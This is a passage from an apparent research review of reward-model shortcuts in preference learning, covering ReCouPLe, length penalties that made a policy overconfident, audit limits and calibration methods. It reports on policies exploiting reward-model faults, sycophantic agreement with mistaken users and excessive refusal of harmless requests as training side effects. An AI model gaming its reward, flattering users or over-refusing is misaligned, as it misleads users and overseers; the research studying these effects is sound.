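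| Encoder's output $\phi$ | Margin in training | Margin with colours swapped | Margin along the reason | Squared difference in $r_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only, $(0,c)$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Size and colour, $(s,c)$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Size only, $(s,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is lowest for the encoder that uses both features, because that encoder has the widest margin in training. Adding a separate loss for the reason wouldn't change this, since the encoder already separates the boxes by size along $\psi$. ReCouPLe's equality version favours the encoder that uses only size, because the boxes differ in $r_\perp$ under the other two encoders.

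The second task is essential because, with the picking task alone, the encoder could output $(c,0)$, which puts colour along the direction for "larger". This encoder would have a margin of 2 along the reason and a penalty of zero, the same as the encoder that uses size. T5 has learned from text how people use the word "larger", but the trajectory encoder has to learn what "larger" looks like from the preference pairs. The placing task rules out $(c,0)$ because the preferred box in that task is blue.

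Even two tasks don't rule out every shortcut. An encoder that can recognise the task from the trajectory could still learn "red when there is no bin, blue when there is one" and encode that rule along $\psi$.

### Results with the colours swapped

Hwang and colleagues built four such tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill. In training, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling and blue for placing and pushing. In the test, they swapped the colours, which reversed the correlation between size and colour. They collected trajectories from policies that handled either the larger or the smaller cube, and the stated reason for the preference in every pair was that the cube is larger.

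The first baseline is a plain Bradley-Terry model for each task, and the second is a single plain model for all tasks. The third, reason-feature preference (RFP), adds a separate Bradley-Terry loss on $\phi^\top\psi$ but doesn't split the reward. Before the swap, almost all the models were at least 83 percent accurate on each task, and most were close to 100 percent. The table gives accuracy after the swap, averaged over the tasks. "State" means the model received the cubes' size, colour and position as numbers.

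| Reward model | State, 2 tasks | State, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one per task | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Plain, all tasks together | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| RFP | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

With images, the separate plain models scored well below 50 percent, so they were mostly following colour. The equality version of ReCouPLe did much better, and with two tasks its advantage was large for both image and state inputs. With four tasks and state inputs, it was only 1.4 points ahead of the plain model trained on all tasks. Training on tasks with opposite colours already breaks much of the correlation, as balancing a dataset does.

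Most of ReCouPLe's gain comes from the penalty on differences in $r_\perp$. Without it, accuracy in the two-task state setting fell from 87.2 to 72.6 percent. Also removing the term that limits $r_\parallel$ made almost no further difference.

The equality version has an advantage in these tests because the two trajectories in a pair differ in little except which cube the robot handles. In another test, the background colour was confounded with the preference, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. The test used two pushing tasks, which again had opposite colours in training. After the colours were swapped, the inequality version did better, with 79.3 and 90.0 percent accuracy on the two tasks, compared with 71.3 and 76.0 for the equality version and 36.7 and 22.7 for a plain model trained on both tasks.

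Hwang and colleagues also used each reward model to score existing trajectories and trained policies on the scores. In the colour-swapped environments, policies trained with ReCouPLe succeeded more often than those trained with the baselines, most noticeably at picking and pulling.

### Transfer to a new task

Similar reasons can apply to different tasks, so a reward model might use them in a task it has no preference pairs for. To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained on three tasks from the Meta-World benchmark: pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and carrying it over a wall. They then tested on a new task, picking up the puck and placing it with no wall in the way.

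On this task, the equality version was 66.3 percent accurate and the inequality version 62.7 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for the plain model and 55.3 percent for RFP. The test had only 100 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 points. The policies succeeded up to twice as often as the baselines, which further supports the result. However, the reward models had learned the most similar training task poorly, with accuracies between 57.7 and 65.7 percent, so they had little to transfer.

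### When the reason is incomplete or wrong

None of the reasons in these experiments came from people. In the cube tasks, the reason was fixed and always correct. In Meta-World, a program compared the two trajectories on each component of the true reward, such as grip or progress towards the goal. It then picked one component at random as the reason, favouring those on which the preferred trajectory had a larger advantage.

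The Meta-World reasons were often incomplete, because the preference depended on all the components and the reason named only one. If a person prefers a trajectory for its firm grip and its smooth path but mentions only the grip, the equality version penalises the model for rewarding smoothness. This may have lowered accuracy on pushing around a wall, which was 89.3 percent for the plain model, 84.3 for the equality version and 82.3 for the inequality version. Hwang and colleagues see no meaningful difference on the training tasks, and with 100 test pairs this one could be chance, but one would expect such a drop if ReCouPLe removed wanted qualities that nobody had mentioned.

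Some reasons were probably also wrong. If the preferred trajectory was one point better on grip and one point worse on progress, the program would give progress as the reason 12 percent of the time. These errors are random, but people may make systematic ones.

Missing reasons did less harm. When only a quarter of the cube pairs had a reason, the equality version's accuracy on picking after the colour swap fell from 82.0 to 78.3 percent. A plain model scored 54.0 percent.

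People may also invent a reason after choosing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps, and some justified the swapped answer with details that appeared only in it. A fluent explanation therefore seems to be weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice, though the study doesn't establish how often people misreport their reasons for choices they really made.

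An invented reason could make a shortcut harder to find. If annotators choose flattering answers and say those answers are more accurate, a method like ReCouPLe would learn to represent flattery along the direction for accuracy, because the encoder learns what the words in the reasons refer to from the same biased choices.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) did collect reasons from people. Annotators compared 350 pairs of trajectories of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The reward model learned to predict these reasons as well as the preferences, an approach closer to RFP than to ReCouPLe. The robot also received a reward for the task itself, and the table shows results for the larger of two weights on the learned reward. The last column reports the judgments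 of three people who did not know which policy had produced each trajectory.

| Reward model trained on | Success | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences, with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Preferences and reasons, with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but a simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards helped more. Adding reasons to the penalty lowered the success rate, but at the smaller weight the combination had the highest success rate, 78.3 percent. Nayak and colleagues didn't plant a shortcut, so their experiment tests whether reasons improve a policy in general, not whether they resolve a confounded feature.

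### Does the meaning of the reason matter?

The embedding may also confuse features. The part of the reward along the reason can be written as

$$r_\parallel=\frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}.$$

If T5's embedding of the reason is orthogonal to its embedding of the task description, $r_\parallel$ is zero for every trajectory and can't explain any preference. T5 may also give "the cube is larger" and "the cube is smaller" similar vectors, in which case opposite reasons would train almost the same direction.

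Hwang and colleagues replaced the fixed reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The equality version's accuracy on picking after the swap rose from 82.0 to 86.7 percent, while the inequality version's fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.0. The method therefore works with varied wording, even when the wording mentions the confounded colour, though all the paraphrases expressed the same correct reason.

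The cube experiments don't show that the meaning of the reason matters. Every pair had the same reason, so it gave the model no information about any particular pair. Under the formula, the loss could be equally low with an irrelevant sentence whose vector had the same angles to the vectors of the task descriptions. The reason may have helped mainly by making the tasks share one direction for the preference. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence, or with "the cube is red", would test this. The background-colour experiment is better evidence because its reasons varied, but it has no control with irrelevant reasons and no comparison with RFP.

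### Images that the reward model ignores

Reward models that take both images and text can learn to judge answers from the text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three datasets of preference pairs about images. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on pairs from the same dataset by only 1.2 points on average. The makers of one dataset had created rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, so a model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without using the image. To correct this, Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the full one and multiply each pair's loss by $\mathcal L_t/(\mathcal L+\mathcal L_t)$, where $\mathcal L_t$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $\mathcal L$ is the full model's. A pair gets a weight of 0.9 if the text-only loss is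 nine times the full model's, and 0.5 if the two are equal. Average accuracy on pairs from the other datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on pairs from the same dataset fell only from 91.4 to 90.2. Best-of-64 selection with the corrected models also produced better answers on all three benchmarks tested, according to GPT-4o. The method doesn't require a list of textual shortcuts in advance, but a text-only model can't reveal visual ones, such as a preference for a certain background. For that case, they suggest training the second model on the background alone.

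## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Many tests of the corrections described so far scored fixed sets of answers or checked only the feature that the researchers meant to correct. A correction can pass such a test while the policy starts using a different shortcut. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced it with one of the simplest corrections, a penalty on length.

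### The experiment

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models whose biases Fein and colleagues had measured. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drew four answers to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. From each score the researchers subtracted a penalty for the answer's length $\ell$ in tokens:

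$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting every extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. Each setting had four training runs of 600 steps with different random seeds.

The researchers then tested the knowledge of the twelve policies and the original model with MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. In a third test, the researchers told each model it might be wrong and counted how often it abandoned a right answer.

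| | Original model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers given up after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

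Answers became a sixth shorter and MMLU accuracy held steady, but on TriviaQA the strongly penalised policies were wrong much more often and slightly more confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with 15 points due to lower accuracy and 4 to higher confidence. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC row) fell from 72 to 65 percent. A developer who looked only at the first two rows, which cover length and MMLU accuracy, would miss these problems and conclude that the penalty had worked.

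Runs without the penalty used the same prompts, reward model and algorithm, and their accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level. The penalty was the only difference, so it must have caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning alone. Rescaling the stated probabilities wouldn't fix the problem, because an adjustment that preserves their order can't change the accuracy or the AUROC. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one such adjustment did largely repair a model's probabilities after RLHF had distorted them.

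The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and at $\lambda=4$ the changes are at or near the limit of what four runs can detect. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the original model already gave in so often that there was little room for an increase.

### Why confidence might replace length

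Reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores, as the experiments on hedged answers showed, and language models tend to write longer answers with more qualifications when they are uncertain. A policy trained with a length penalty can drop the qualifications first, because this shortens the answer and raises its score from the reward model.

This reward model has other faults that a policy could exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the choices of a strong language model. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 of 17 suspicious attributes that the language model chose against, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. The researchers didn't test confidence.

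The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, because dropping a qualification doesn't by itself make a right answer wrong. The penalty may also have damaged the model's recall in some other way that didn't show up on MMLU, which requires only a single letter as an answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model favoured confidence among the trained policy's own answers. They expect that comparing the reward model's scores for more and less confident answers of equal length would confirm their explanation.

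Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on another.

### Two shortcuts, one correction

This can happen even when a correction works as intended. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, while users care only about accuracy. Among the reference policy's answers, longer ones tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and more accurate (0.3), and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

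If the three features are normally distributed with an average of zero, the policy that solves the KL-penalised objective has the averages

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,c,$$

where $\phi$ lists the features, $c$ lists their weights in the reward and $\Sigma$ holds their correlations. Each feature therefore moves by its own weight plus the weight of every other feature times its correlation with it. The table uses $\beta=1$.

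| Reward | Length | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| Length and confidence removed | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.61 |

Removing the reward for length shortens the answers, as intended, but doubles the gain in confidence and lowers accuracy. The reward for confidence is the same in the first two rows, but the reward for length had been limiting confidence because longer answers contain more hedging.

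Part of the lost accuracy comes from the weaker total reward, which doesn't move the policy as far from the reference. The last column shows results with each reward rescaled so that all three policies have the same KL divergence from the reference, which removes this effect. Correcting only length is still worse than correcting nothing, and correcting both shortcuts is best.

### What an audit can and cannot detect

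Developers usually estimate a correction on audit data, a fixed set of answers, and often test it on the same kind of data. In the example, an audit would correctly find that the reward's weight on length had fallen from 1 to 0 and that the other weights hadn't changed. But the damage depends on how the features are correlated in the reference policy's answers, and it appears only in policy-generated data, the answers that the policy writes after training.

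Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

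They then prove that no score computed from audit data alone can distinguish among success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the audit includes the true quality of every answer. RewardBench and RM-Bench accuracy are both scores of this kind.

The proof needs only a few reference policies. In the next table, the reward model, its correction for length and the audit data are the same as in the example, but the correlations between length and the other two features in the reference policy's answers vary.

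| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Each audit score is the same in all five rows because the audit has not changed. The published proof uses four reference policies with slightly different numbers.

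This result is about guarantees, and audit scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

If the audit answers come from the reference policy itself, however, developers can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the exact solution. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

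A second theorem shows that developers can always identify the outcome if they know the average true quality and the average of every listed shortcut under both policies, before and after the correction. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, which refer to exactly those averages, but it is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

The definition of substitution covers any change in another shortcut, even a decrease. In the published proof, the policy labelled as harmful substitution exploits the second shortcut less than before. Likewise, a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic and more accurate would be labelled a contaminated success, although most developers would be pleased with it. Reports therefore need to give the direction of each change along with the label.

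The choice of audit data can also change the correction. In one simulation, the reward depended on both length and its square, so the effect of added length differed between short and long answers. When the audit answers were of average length, the fitted weight on length was 1.0, and removing it led to harmful substitution. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average, the fitted weight was −1.4, and removing it increased the reward for length and raised true quality.

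### Post-hoc calibration, tested again

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* describes a published correction that shows the same gap between audit and optimisation in real reward models. The method treats a reward as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length,

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\ell(y)).$$

The calibration method predicts each answer's reward from its length, using a regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length, and subtracts this prediction from the original reward. It needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. In the original tests, it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained with DPO on the calibrated rewards had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

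The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. This is wrong wherever longer answers contain more useful information. The regression also causes a problem by pooling answers to different prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length, but every answer to one prompt gets 0 points and every answer to another gets 4. For simplicity, the table uses a straight-line fit instead of the method's flexible curve.

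| | Prompt 1, 100 tokens | Prompt 1, 200 tokens | Prompt 2, 500 tokens | Prompt 2, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction from length | −0.35 | 0.59 | 3.41 | 4.35 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.35 | −0.59 | 0.59 | −0.35 |

After calibration, reward and length are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.94 points less than the shorter one. The calibration has added a length bias to a reward model that had none. The size of this bias is partly arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine each prompt's reward offset. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before fitting the curve would avoid the problem.

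Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on the five reward models from the linear projection experiments. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. The results were quite different among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares. The win rates in the table compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, so 50 percent means no change.

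| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | After projection | Length-controlled win rate, calibration | Length-controlled win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
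| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the sign of the correlation in all three Skywork models and made it stronger in three of the four newer models. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it pushed the correlation the other way and left all four newer models with a stronger preference for long solutions than any of them had before. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards, so the pooled curve slopes downwards and subtracting it favours length. Calibration lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks from 71.5 to 67.9 percent and changed the other models' accuracy by less than a percentage point.

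Linear projection did better overall. It moved the correlation towards zero in every model on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate in four of the five. On GSM8K it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8 to 36.4 percent and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also developed the projection method, so they were comparing their own method with a competing one. They used the competing method's standard settings and did not tune them for each model.

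The correlation within prompts is a better diagnostic than the pooled one, but it doesn't predict the win rates reliably. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest bias against length in the table, but its win rate still rose. Projection removed nearly all of the AllenAI model's bias, but its win rate fell to 46.2 percent. Some of the lost quality may come from changes in other features, which nobody measured in this test, so the cause could be either overcorrection or substitution.

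The win rates are also an imperfect measure of quality. Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed only the length that a model's instructions asked for, and its length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent.

### Shorter answers and agreement with the user

A length penalty could also affect features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model judge labelled each answer by whether it endorsed what the poster had done. Answers that endorsed it were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and prompts.

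This makes sense if telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. A length penalty would then discourage criticism. If a token is about four characters, the extra length would lower an answer's reward by about 2.5 points at $\lambda=8$.

The link between length and sycophancy is modest and depends on the measure. The answers come from a dataset published by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which also contains each model's separate verdict on whether the poster was at fault. When models sided with the poster in that verdict, their answers were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72 percent of answers. The direction of the link may also vary, because Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. The analysis shows that substitution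 between length and sycophancy is possible, but the training experiment showed no clear sign of it.

### Thirty corrections and no certificate

Lamparth and colleagues then found that none of the 30 works in their survey provides the evidence that their second theorem requires for a correction.

| Evidence | Works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 | Length balancing, post-hoc calibration, linear projection |
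| Policies improved, but other shortcuts went unmeasured or only partly measured | 12 | ODIN, RRM, Crome, length augmentation |
| No clear measurement of the correction's effect on policy quality | 13 | PRISM, patterning |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of failure comes from the new tests described above. Many of the other 25 corrections may have worked, but their published results are also consistent with contaminated success or harmful substitution. Even improved quality on one test doesn't rule out harm, as the steady MMLU scores in the length experiment show.

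A few works did track something besides their main target. Crome's developers, for instance, measured how often policies refused harmless requests under best-of-N and found the rate 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model. No work in the survey measured how confident a policy's answers were, although a length correction is likely to affect this.

PRISM corrects several shortcuts at once, and the example with length and confidence shows why that can help. But its near-zero correlations come from RM-Bench's fixed answers, so they don't show what a policy will do when it writes its own. PRISM's list of shortcuts also omits confidence, so a policy could start exploiting that instead without affecting any of the reported figures. For these reasons, Lamparth and colleagues class PRISM's outcome as undetermined.

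The survey's verdict on PRISM seems slightly too harsh in one respect. The survey records no isolated effect of PRISM on policy quality, but Ye and colleagues did measure one on AlpacaEval 2. By the standard the survey applies to RRM, PRISM belongs in the table's second row. It would still lack a certificate, because length is the only shortcut measured in the policies Ye and colleagues tested.

### How far the evidence reaches

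The main experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers. In the closest comparison, Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. They showed this with examples but did not measure it against policies trained without the penalty.

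Calling the result harmful substitution also depends on treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality. If MMLU were the measure, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. The policies were trained on general requests, and the researchers did not report whether people preferred the shorter answers on those requests. They also measured confidence on TriviaQA, although their definition concerns the training prompts.

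It is also unclear whether the penalised policies refused more questions or gave unusable replies. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure this. They consider it unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with known correct ones, but a refusal would also be marked wrong. Some replies may be missing from some of the published averages. At $\lambda=8$ the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, is 0.41, while the overall gap is 0.43. If both covered the same answers, the calibration error couldn't be smaller than the overall gap, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. Replies without a readable probability may have been counted as wrong in the accuracy figure but left out of the calibration error.

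The classification compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. The researchers reply that the biases these corrections target are mostly shifts in the average. That is reasonable for length but less so for confidence, because the harm depends on which answers become more confident.

The theory also relies on a list of shortcuts that someone has to choose. The researchers reply that anyone who corrects a feature has declared it a shortcut, so the theory applies even if the preference pairs can't show that it is one. But this covers only the corrected feature. To find substitution in the length experiment, someone also had to decide that confidence was a shortcut, even though confidence is useful when it matches accuracy. The researchers add that partly useful features normally count as relevant under their criterion,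 so their method should miss some substitutions but rarely report false ones.

### What to report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every corrected reward model on a policy, with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning. The test results should include changes in true quality and in other shortcuts, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should use different criteria from the reward model, because a judge with the same faults will give high ratings to answers that exploit them.

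They also ask for the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, which would reveal a change in scale. Developers should compute correlations within prompts if the policy will choose between answers to the same prompt. If quality falls, they should also run the partial-removal test.

The outcome can depend on the reference policy, so they recommend testing at least two from different model families. They also suggest fitting the correction on more than one kind of audit data, such as some answers labelled by people and others by a language model. Even then, developers can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

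These checks take more work than running a benchmark, and the length experiment doesn't meet all of them, since it used only one reference policy. Best-of-N is an easier place to start because it requires no training. A developer could draw 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, pick the answer that scores highest under the original reward model and the one that scores highest under the corrected model, and compare the two sets for accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with mistaken users.
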